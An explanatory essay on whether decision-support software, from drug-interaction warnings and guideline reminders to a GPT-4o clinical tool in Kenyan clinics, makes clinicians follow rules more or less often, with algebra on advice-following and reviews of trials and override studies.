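# Does AI decision support make people follow rules better or worse?

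## What it means to follow a rule with machine advice

Decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a score and leaves the decision to them. Doctors use it when they prescribe, judges when they decide whom to release before trial, military officers when they choose targets, and software engineers when an AI agent asks for permission to act. All of these decisions are subject to rules, such as treatment guidelines, legal presumptions, the laws of war and security policies. Even sound advice can make people follow such rules less often, though one would expect the opposite. To find out which has happened, we first have to be careful about what "following" means.

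A doctor is treating a 70-year-old for a chest infection. The patient already takes simvastatin, a statin, to lower cholesterol. When the doctor orders clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, a warning appears on the screen that the two drugs interact. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down, so simvastatin builds up in the blood, roughly tenfold according to research cited in *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* (Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues, 2015). High levels can damage muscle. In the worst form, rhabdomyolysis, the damage can spread to the kidneys and kill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2011) therefore changed the wording on the simvastatin label from "avoid" to "contraindicated", meaning that doctors should not give the two together. In Britain, *Simvastatin* (Drug Safety Update, 2012) also listed the pair as contraindicated.

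The doctor is the operator, the person who makes or approves the decision. The warning is the decision support. The label is the rule, a norm that binds the operator. An override is going ahead against a machine's warning or recommendation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system for an experiment, described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. An operator who met such a warning in that system could either remove the drug or override the warning by typing a reason and prescribing anyway.

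A hospital would want the warning because the doctor who orders the antibiotic is often not the one who ordered the statin. *Co-Medication of Statins with Contraindicated Drugs*, an analysis of a national sample of insurance claims, found that 2.84% of people on this type of statin also received a drug that the rules forbid alongside it. Most of these combinations involved prescriptions from two different medical institutions. Simvastatin with clarithromycin was the second most frequent pair.

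### Advice, rule and outcome

Studies of decision support often merge three quantities that are separate in this case. Advice-following is doing what the machine recommends, rule-following is doing what the rule requires, and the outcome is what happens to the patient. If the doctor heeds the warning and orders azithromycin, an antibiotic that doesn't affect the enzyme, and the patient recovers, the doctor has followed both the advice and the rule, and the outcome is good. But a doctor can follow one without the other, and a patient can do badly even when the doctor follows both.

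Suppose clarithromycin is the only suitable antibiotic for a patient on simvastatin. According to the US label text in the database DrugCentral, if a short course of such a drug is unavoidable, the doctor must suspend simvastatin until the course ends. A doctor who clicks through the warning and tells the patient to stop the statin for a week has kept the rule, but the hospital logs an override. Specialists disagree about whether this is good medicine. In a news report by Reinberg (2013), *Statins plus certain antibiotics may set off toxic reaction, study says*, the researcher Amit Garg suggested the pause as one workable strategy, while Gregg Fonarow of the American Heart Association wanted patients to stay on their statins and doctors to choose another antibiotic. Either approach would keep the rule, but only Fonarow's would also follow the warning.

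A doctor can also break a rule by following the machine's advice. The FDA's 2011 revision added posaconazole, an antifungal drug, to the list of drugs that doctors must not combine with simvastatin. If a hospital's software still used the older list, a doctor who ordered posaconazole for a patient on simvastatin would see no warning. Because the software is meant to warn about such combinations, the lack of a warning amounts to advice to go ahead, and a doctor who followed that advice would break the rule.

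A patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the doctor followed the rule against combining certain antibiotics with statins. *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription* (Patel, Shariff and colleagues, 2013) compared about 76,000 older statin users in Ontario who received clarithromycin or the related drug erythromycin with about 68,000 who received azithromycin. Per 10,000 patients, the riskier antibiotics were associated with 2 extra hospital admissions for rhabdomyolysis, 126 extra admissions for acute kidney injury and 25 extra deaths. This harm is serious for a health system, since doctors can easily avoid the combination, but an individual doctor who breaks the rule will nearly always see no harm. "Most people will be fine," Garg, one of the study's investigators, told Reinberg. Patients can also die when the doctor follows the rule, and the study's figures imply that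 roughly 0.45% of the azithromycin patients did.

Even the size of the average harm is in dispute. Mesgarpour and colleagues used Austrian insurance data to compare people who took clarithromycin with a statin to people who took clarithromycin alone. Those on both drugs were about twice as likely to die or enter hospital within 30 days, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, heart disease, diabetes and other antibiotics. Because the study counted any hospital admission or death, it could easily have missed an increase in a rare muscle injury. The data also did not record whether doctors had told patients to pause the statin. If many had, the patients were safe partly because their doctors were following the rule in a way that prescription records don't show.

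Outcomes are a slow and noisy way to find out whether operators follow a rule, since it took data from 144,000 patients to detect the effect of breaking this one.

### The accounting

A little algebra connects advice-following to rule-following. Take a decision with two options, one that keeps the rule and one that breaks it. In the case, the decision is whether the patient will take both drugs at the same time. Let q be the share of cases in which the machine's advice matches the rule. Let r be the chance that the operator follows advice that matches the rule, and w the chance that the operator follows advice that breaks it. An operator can end up keeping the rule either by following matching advice or by refusing advice that breaks the rule, so the rate of rule-following with support is

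C = q·r + (1 − q)(1 − w).

The figure to set against C is the unaided baseline b, which is how often operators keep the rule without the machine's advice.

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Suppose operators keep the rule 80% of the time on their own (b), follow matching advice 90% of the time (r) and follow rule-breaking advice 60% of the time (w). For every 1,000 decisions:

| Share of advice that matches the rule (q) | Rule kept by following advice | Rule kept by refusing advice | Rule kept in total | Advice followed in total |
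|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 20 | 875 | 885 |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 800 | 840 |
| 70% | 630 | 120 | 750 | 810 |

Without support, the same operators would keep the rule 800 times. With q at 95%, C is 87.5% and support helps. With q at 70% and the same operators, screen and habits, C is 75% and support hurts. The acceptance rate in the last column can be misleading on its own. In the bottom row, operators accept the machine's advice 81% of the time but break the rule more often than they would without it.

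The break-even point is as high as 80% because bad advice lowers compliance more than good advice raises it. Matching advice raises these operators' compliance by ten percentage points, from 80% to 90%, while rule-breaking advice lowers it by forty, to 40%, so it takes four pieces of good advice to offset one piece of bad advice. If the operators were better at refusing bad advice, so that w was 30% instead of 60%, the loss would shrink to ten points and support would break even with only half of its advice matching the rule.

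Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a similar formula for the accuracy of people who get advice from an AI. Theirs starts with the judgment the person would have made alone and includes how often the person switches when the AI disagrees. For the invented operators, r is 90% if the 20% who start out wrong switch to correct advice half of the time. Similarly, w is 60% if the 80% who start out right switch to wrong advice half of the time and the other 20% break the rule anyway. The operators are therefore equally likely to switch whether the advice is good or bad, which means they can't tell the difference. C is then exactly midway between b and q, so support helps them only when the machine is more accurate than they are.

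Real people do somewhat better than a coin, but they don't take full advantage of the machine. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it was right and the person had started out wrong, people took the advice in 34% of cases. When it was wrong and the person had started out right, people kept their own answer in 80% of cases. These tasks measure accuracy rather than obedience to a rule, but the same arithmetic applies. If the unaided baseline is again 80%, those rates give an r of about 87%, a w of 36% and a C of about 82%. That is a gain of under two points, from a machine slightly less accurate than its users.

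This arithmetic assumes that unaided operators do equally well on the cases the machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. That is doubtful, because hard cases are probably hard for both. Berger and colleagues also had a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle disagreements between the AI and a first person. The second person chose correctly in 71% of disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If operators would have got the same cases wrong anyway, the damage from bad advice is less than the forty points above. Comparing C with b is still sound because both are averages over all cases, but assuming that b is the same for every case is not a reliable way to calculate the damage from bad advice.

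The formula also works only if the decision has just two possible answers. If there are more, a doctor can refuse bad advice and still break the rule, for example by rejecting a suggestion to use erythromycin but choosing telithromycin, which the simvastatin label also forbids. In that case, (1 − w) is an upper limit on how often refusal keeps the rule. The decision should be scored by whether the patient takes simvastatin and a forbidden drug at the same time, not by whether the doctor pressed "override", because a doctor who overrides the warning but pauses the statin has kept the rule.

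C is a rate, but people affected by violations may care more about the total number, which is N(1 − C) for N decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that support cuts violations from 200 to 125 per thousand decisions, but also speeds up the work so that operators make 2,000 decisions instead of 1,000. Violations then rise from 200 to 250. In this example, total violations rise if the number of decisions grows by more than 60%. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the extra decisions are. More prescriptions may mean that more sick people get treatment, while more air strikes put more bystanders at risk. The count also gives a trivial violation the same weight as a lethal one.

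### What each kind of study can measure

A randomized trial gives the support to some operators but not others and compares how often each group follows the rule. This compares C with b directly and is the best evidence there is on whether support helps or hurts. But the trial measures C as a single number and does not separate q from r and w. A trial of a system whose advice was nearly always right therefore gives little guidance about the same system two years later, when its list of drugs is out of date.

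Override studies are far more common, since hospitals log every warning and every click; Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The logs show how often people follow advice, which is compatible with almost any rate of rule-following. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out how far accuracy can vary at a given override rate. If a machine is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, they could be right in every case, by overriding only its incorrect recommendations, or in just a third of cases, by overriding only correct ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same complaint about laboratory research, where many experimenters report how often people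 agree with an AI or switch to its answer, and neither figure shows whether they were right to.

Agreement is also a flawed measure of influence because it counts a doctor who was going to order azithromycin anyway as having complied. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the chance that a person goes with the machine when their own judgment differs from its advice. Measuring this requires getting the person's answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so, but working hospitals rarely do. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so their results may not carry over to doctors or judges.

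Judging whether physicians who override warnings are following the rules requires reviewing individual cases. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication warnings in a Seoul emergency department. Physicians overrode 92.9% of them, and reviewers who read the patients' records judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate, because most of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient. These percentages do not describe warnings in general, because the sample leaned towards warnings that doctors often override and left out drug interactions. Of the warnings, 182 were logged as accepted, but in at least 155 of those the physician cancelled the order and placed it again within 48 hours. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate (their agreement scored 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect),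 and no study can measure C precisely when experts cannot agree on the right decision.

Pharmacy registers allow researchers to measure rule-following without relying on clicks. Settergren, Eiermann and Mannheimer (2013), in *Adherence to Drug Label Recommendations for Avoiding Drug Interactions Causing Statin-Induced Myopathy*, used Swedish records of dispensed drugs to see whether doctors avoided the combinations that labels warn against. This measures rule-following itself across a whole country, but the records don't show what any machine advised. They also don't show whether a patient took both drugs or the doctor said to pause the statin.

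The term w matters most when the machine is wrong, but it is hard to measure from ordinary records because nobody in the clinic knows at the time which advice is wrong. Seeded-error experiments solve this by planting the mistakes. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine simulated patients each, with one real prescribing error per patient. The software caught the error for three patients, missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug for another three, and was not used for the remaining three. This design measures r, w and b, but not q, because the experimenters decide how often the machine is wrong. Participants may also take less care with simulated patients than with real ones.

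In these experiments, automation bias means using a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as with the posaconazole order that drew no warning. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the machine, such as withholding a safe and necessary drug because of a false alarm. Both kinds of error affect w, although withholding a safe drug breaks a rule only if some guideline required the doctor to give it.

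Casualty records from war are the hardest evidence to use for judging whether people follow rules better or worse. Casualties depend on the number of attacks as well as the care taken in each one, so a force that becomes more careful per attack can still kill more civilians by attacking more often. Casualty counts also don't measure violations. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, forbids attacks on civilians and excessive harm to them, but not every civilian death is a breach, and an unlawful attack may kill no one.

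## Reminders: clinical trials of decision support

Doctors have taken part in more than a hundred controlled trials of decision support, and most of the systems in those trials work as reminders. Software compares the age, diagnoses, drugs and test results in a patient's electronic record with a guideline, for example that people with diabetes should have regular eye examinations. If the guideline applies and the record doesn't show that anyone has followed it, a message appears while the doctor is writing the order or the note, when the message is easiest to act on. In the ideal case, the doctor knows the rule and agrees with it but would have forgotten it in a busy clinic.

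Doctors may break a rule because they forget it, but also because they disagree with the guideline, run out of time or have a patient who refuses, and a reminder does little about these other reasons. *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*, a trial in 269 Catalan primary care centres, comes close to isolating the lapses that a reminder can fix. Staff in every centre received monthly feedback on how well they followed clinical recommendations. In about half of the centres, chosen at random, staff also saw on-screen reminders for ten conditions during the visit. The reminders raised the rate at which staff dealt with the recommendations by 20.6% in relative terms. Combined with the trial's reported odds ratio of 1.29, this implies a rise from roughly 24% to 29%. Both groups received the same feedback, so the gain came from seeing the reminders during the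 visit.

### The average gain

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials, mostly randomized, with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 doctors and other providers. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 7.6. In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a typical system would bring the figure to about 45%.

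This is the strongest evidence that decision support makes people follow rules more often. In the notation of the previous section, it is a direct estimate of C minus b. But the trials scored doctors on whether they gave the care that the software recommended, so the advice almost necessarily matched the rule. When q is 1, C equals r, the chance that operators follow advice that matches the rule. The trials therefore measure the effect of correct reminders and do not measure the errors that wrong advice causes.

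The gain is also small compared with the room for improvement. If 39.4% of patients receive recommended care, 60.6% do not, and 5.8 points is about a tenth of that gap. Forgetting could explain more than a tenth of the lapses, because some of those patients had good reasons to go without the care and some doctors surely ignored reminders that would have helped. But most of the lapses still occurred with reminders in place. Even when Kwan and colleagues counted only the most improved measure from each trial, the average gain was 8.5 points, which would still leave more than half of patients without the recommended care.

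Reminders improved documentation by 7.1 points, test ordering by 6.8, vaccination by 5.9 and prescribing by 4.4. A plausible explanation for the smaller effect on prescribing is that doctors usually have a reason for the drug they chose, so they are less willing to change it than to record something they forgot.

### Why the average is a poor forecast

The trials' results differed far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than luck, was 76%. The interval of 4.0 to 7.6 describes the precision of the average, so a hospital can't use it to predict what its own system will do. Gains in the most successful quarter of trials ran from 10 to 62 points, so other trials must have found very little. Some systems may have made no difference or lowered compliance, even though the average was positive.

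Kwan and colleagues looked for features that were associated with larger gains. Each row below compares trials with and without the feature.

| Feature of the system or trial | Extra gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The patients were children | 14.7 | 8.4 to 21.0 |
| Doctors had to give a reason for not following the advice | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| Doctors could carry out the recommended action within the tool | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
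| The trial had fewer patients than the median | 3.7 | 0.2 to 7.3 |
| The trial took place in the United States | 3.7 | 0 to 7.4 |
| The designers took alert fatigue into account | 1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the trials themselves, because nobody assigned the features at random. A hospital that requires reasons may differ from other hospitals in many ways. The larger gains in small trials also call for caution, since researchers may be less likely to publish a small trial with a disappointing result. When Kwan and colleagues considered the features together, only two remained in the model. Trials in children gained an extra 13.6 points, and trials where few patients had been receiving the recommended care gained an extra 3.2. Neither feature noticeably reduced the disagreement between trials, so it is still largely unknown why some systems achieve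 gains of 30 points and others none.

A reminder could fail because it doesn't address the doctor's concern. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. The doctor who sees it is worried that a very sick patient will get worse, and isn't thinking about the harm antibiotic overuse does to public health. Restating the rule doesn't ease that worry.

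An earlier review of 28 trials, by Shojania and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, found a similar average gain, with a median of 4.2 points. Later papers disagree about the spread of its results. *Developing a targeted, theory-informed implementation intervention using two theoretical frameworks* puts the middle half of them between 0.8 and 18.8 points, while *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* puts it between 0.5 and 6.6. The Cochrane review also found that systems worked better when they required a response. This only partly confirms the later review's result, because the two reviews share an author and probably many of the same trials.

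Better technology does not seem to have made reminders much more effective. Nearly three quarters of the trials that Kwan and colleagues included appeared from 2009 onwards, when American hospitals were quickly adopting electronic records, and the typical gain was still in single figures. Computer-generated reminders printed on paper have done about as well. *The Role of eHealth in Optimizing Preventive Care* reports that they improved care by a median of 7%, and by more when the sheet had space for the doctor to write a response.

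### Antibiotic prompts with a large effect

A series of American trials called INSPIRE tested a different kind of message about antibiotics. Doctors usually have to treat pneumonia before the laboratory can identify the bacterium. National guidance favours standard antibiotics for most patients, but doctors often choose extended-spectrum drugs, which also kill resistant bacteria, in case the infection is resistant. Unnecessary use of these drugs exposes patients to side effects and makes later resistant infections more likely.

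Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomized 59 hospitals belonging to one private company, HCA Healthcare. In 29 of them, when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug for pneumonia outside intensive care during the first three days, software estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection. The researchers had built its model, which used more than 50 variables, from the records of about 200,000 patients. If the estimated risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic, which the doctor could switch to with one click. Doctors could override the prompt.

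In the hospitals with prompts, use of extended-spectrum drugs in the first three days fell by 28.4% relative to the other 30 hospitals. The share of patients who received any such drug, which is easier to compare with the trials above, fell from 50.0% to 38.1% in the hospitals with prompts and from 51.5% to 50.1% in the rest, a difference of about ten points. This is nearly twice the average effect that Kwan and colleagues found, and around the bottom of the top quarter of their results. Transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly between the groups.

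Drug use is an indirect measure of whether each doctor chose correctly, but in this case it is a close one. The software rated more than 96% of the patients as low-risk, so nearly every extended-spectrum prescription that doctors avoided was one the guidance would have discouraged. Fewer than 2% of the low-risk patients later had a positive culture for a resistant organism.

It is less clear that the prompt deserves the credit. Both groups of hospitals received education about the national guidelines, but hospitals with the prompt also received:

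- monthly coaching calls, where the other hospitals had quarterly ones
- instruction on how the software estimated risk and how rare resistant infections were locally
- reports on prescribing by hospital, department and individual clinician, including how clinicians responded to the prompt
- a visit from the lead investigators, and extra webinars, if they asked for them

Doctors switched to a standard drug for only 591 (12.5%) of the 4,718 patients for whom the prompt appeared. Those 591 patients were under 3% of all pneumonia patients in those hospitals. The larger change came before any prompt could appear. Doctors in those hospitals first chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the comparison hospitals. An analyst who saw only the 87.5% override rate in the log might well have recommended switching the system off.

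Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts that resistant infections were rarer than they had thought, or they may have responded to the coaching and personal feedback. Gohil and colleagues favour the prompts as the explanation, because prescribing changed within three months and education campaigns usually take longer. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because such campaigns don't always include as much coaching and feedback as this trial did. The trial shows that the combination of prompts, coaching and feedback works, at least in hospitals that volunteer for it. Of the 138 eligible hospitals, 79 declined to take part.

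The result has held up in other infections, though the size of the effect varies. A parallel trial in the same hospitals, *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024), found a reduction of 17.4%, according to the review *Use of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Improved Diagnosis of Urinary Tract Infections*. The researchers then ran two more trials in 92 hospitals, for skin and abdominal infections. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the 36,861 patients with cancer from all four trials. Use of extended-spectrum drugs among these patients fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the infection, even though their immune systems may be weak and one would expect doctors to be more cautious and ignore the prompts. The prompts in these trials gave doctors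 a numerical estimate of the risk they were worried about, which may be why the effect was larger than that of an ordinary reminder.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Older reminders cover only the situations that someone has written a rule for. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a doctor's free-text notes and comment on almost any case. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested whether such comments help. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and usually no senior colleague to consult.

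Penda had already used fixed reminders for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to the relevant guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. A gain of about 50 percentage points would be near the top of the range that Kwan and colleagues found, but it did not come from a trial. Penda had no comparison group and was running other quality programmes at the same time.

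The newer tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background. Each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the model checks it against a summary of Kenyan guidelines in its prompt. A green mark means no concern. A yellow mark means there is advice, which the officer may open or ignore. A red mark brings up a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

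Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a random half of its officers. Outside physicians, who did not know which officers had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits (5.5 percentage points) and one treatment error in every 14 (7.2 percentage points). The gain was similar in size to those in the older trials, though they measured different outcomes. Many treatment errors remained even with the tool, since the figures imply that more than half of the visits without it contained one.

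These numbers warrant caution. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The physicians also saw only the written record. If a red alert leads an officer to write down an examination they had done anyway, the notes improve without any change in care. This problem probably matters most for history-taking errors, which fell by 32%, more than any other kind.

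The software alone had little effect in the first month. Officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same for officers without it, for whom the model ran silently. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in this period, which could have been chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed respected colleagues as advocates, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% for officers with the tool, while it stayed near 40% for those without it.

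Officers also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. As in the INSPIRE hospitals, some of the improvement happened before the software issued any alert.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a more rigorous test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An independent panel of family physicians rated 2,000 of the consultations. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

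The measures closest to rule-following did not improve. Among patients with a fever, officers made the correct decision about antibiotics, which was sometimes to withhold them, in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also made no detectable difference to incorrect malaria prescriptions, treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons included very few patients (315 for antibiotics and 59 for malaria drugs), so they could have missed a moderate gain. The panel did judge plans made with the tool more appropriate, but that is weaker evidence than counts of correct prescriptions, which did not favour the tool.

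Officers often received good advice in red alerts but did not follow it fully. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The rate of advice-following is therefore about 20%, or 77% if partial following counts.

The panel found the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. At most 232 of these 716 unjustified decisions were outright refusals. Even if every refusal and every case of full compliance had been unjustified, at least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have come from officers who accepted part of the advice. Officers probably often took the easy part of a recommendation and left out something that the panel thought important.

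Unlike Penda's own rollout, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the tool, which may be why the results were weaker. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

### From better care to better health

Patients in the Kenyan trial did not do measurably better when their officers had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of these patients and 2.0% of the others. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. The two groups of officers had seen patients in quite different mixes of clinics, so the better guide is the estimate adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. That estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool,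 but the range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have had no effect.

Kwan and colleagues found 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints such as blood pressure control, bleeding or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from a decline of 0.7 points to an improvement of 1.9.

A number of this size is unsurprising. If following a guideline lowered a patient's risk of a bad outcome by five percentage points, an unusually large benefit, then a reminder that led doctors to follow it for 5.8 more patients in every hundred would prevent 5.8 × 0.05, or 0.29, bad outcomes per hundred patients. Only the patients whose care changed can benefit, and most of those would have been fine anyway. Many guidelines improve health far less than this one. The effect on outcomes is smaller still in primary care, because many patients have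 illnesses that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's investigators, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Defenders of decision support can fairly reply that the trials are too small to detect the benefits one should expect. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Penda's earlier study had found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if errors caused every treatment failure, cutting errors by 13% would lower the failure rate only from 2% to about 1.74%. A trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. With the trial's own assumptions about clustering and dropout, detecting the drop to 1.74% would take roughly 140,000 patients by the standard formula. Agweyu and colleagues also cite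 simulations in which detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as hospital admission and death, would take more than 100,000 patients.

The reply is right about benefits, but it applies equally to harms. A trial that can't detect a modest improvement can't rule out a modest deterioration either, so finding no difference doesn't prove that a reminder is harmless. Agweyu and colleagues make the same point about rare severe events.

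One trial suggests that the worry applies in practice. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms of its own and doctors often miss it, so it seems ideal for a reminder. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomized 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. For half of them, a doctor or other prescriber who opened the record saw a pop-up alert about the injury, with a link to a menu of relevant tests.

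The alert prompted doctors to act about as well as most reminders do. Doctors recorded the injury for 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% of those without. They also ordered intravenous fluids, urine tests and repeat blood tests more often, by two to four percentage points. Patients did no better overall. Within two weeks, 21.3% of those in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the other group.

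In the two hospitals that did not train doctors, however, 15.6% of patients with the alert died (59 people), against 8.6% of those without it (33 people). Wilson and colleagues doubt that this difference was due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.3% of the time, and adjusting for the patients' condition reduced the gap but did not remove it. The death rate among similar patients in these hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%, so the alert group's rate looked unusual.

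There are good reasons to doubt this finding. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% both with and without the alert, so any split that showed more deaths with the alert in one group of hospitals had to show fewer in the other. In the four teaching hospitals, 7.9% of patients with the alert died, against 9.0% without it. Wilson and colleagues also could not find a cause. Extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that alerts may distract doctors from more important care, or may lead them to act when nothing is needed. The harm is a serious possibility that deserves another trial, but it has not been established.

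The lack of benefit is easier to explain, because a reminder can only be as useful as the rule behind it. Doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury in general, and the alert told them about the condition without telling them what to do for the particular patient. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, but also with more dialysis. Results also differed by study design. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies had reported better outcomes for patients, while the three randomized trials were less favourable and suggested possible harm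 in some groups.

Wilson's team later tested an alert with a more specific message in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023). It appeared only when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make the injury worse. Zoler (2022) reported in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that doctors in this trial of more than 5,000 patients stopped such drugs significantly more often with the alert, and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. That subgroup result needs the same caution as the deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals.

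## Overridden warnings and alert fatigue

Unlike reminders, which prompt doctors to do something they have left undone, drug warnings prompt them to reverse a decision they have just made. Doctors reject most of these warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with a 95% interval of 73.0% to 86.7%.

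The usual explanation for overrides is alert fatigue, in which people respond appropriately to warnings less often because there are too many of them or too many are irrelevant. If so, a hospital that adds warnings to enforce its rules may make its existing warnings less effective. But a doctor can also override a warning because it is wrong about the patient, which breaks no rule.

Warnings are often wrong about the patient because they come from matching each new order against a list of risky combinations. The software uses the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and in some systems age and test results. Doctors who override a warning often have to pick a reason from a menu. The reasons that Poly and colleagues collected from 23 studies show what this matching misses. Doctors said that the patient had taken the combination before without trouble, that the medication list was out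 of date, that the patient did not have the recorded allergy, or that the drugs were unlikely to interact when given by that route.

### What an override rate counts

Many override rates are based on clicks, which overstate how often doctors reject the advice. A doctor may dismiss a warning about a high dose and then lower the dose ten minutes later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance both from clicks and from later changes in the patient's chart. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by charts in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. The chart method overstates acceptance, since some of these doctors would have changed the order without any warning.

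Overrides are harder to classify when the doctor promises to monitor the patient. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for an override, and many rules permit a risky drug combination if the doctor monitors the patient, for example with blood tests. The doctor follows such a rule only if they actually order the tests. Hussain and colleagues cite a primary care study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the doctor had promised it.

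Two studies show that even an accurate override rate can mislead. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reported on 37,100 warnings that advised doctors at a Boston hospital to change a dose because of the patient's kidney function. Doctors overrode all of them. Reviewers judged only 12.5% of the warnings appropriate, and they judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study in which doctors overrode 87% of warnings about the most dangerous drug interactions. Reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. By the reviewers' judgments, doctors wrongly dismissed about 10% of the kidney warnings and about 87% of the interaction warnings, even though the override rate was higher for the kidney warnings.

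### How many warnings doctors wrongly dismiss

The share of warnings that doctors wrongly dismiss is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that are inappropriate. Both vary widely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues, who looked only at interaction warnings, found rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to over 90%.

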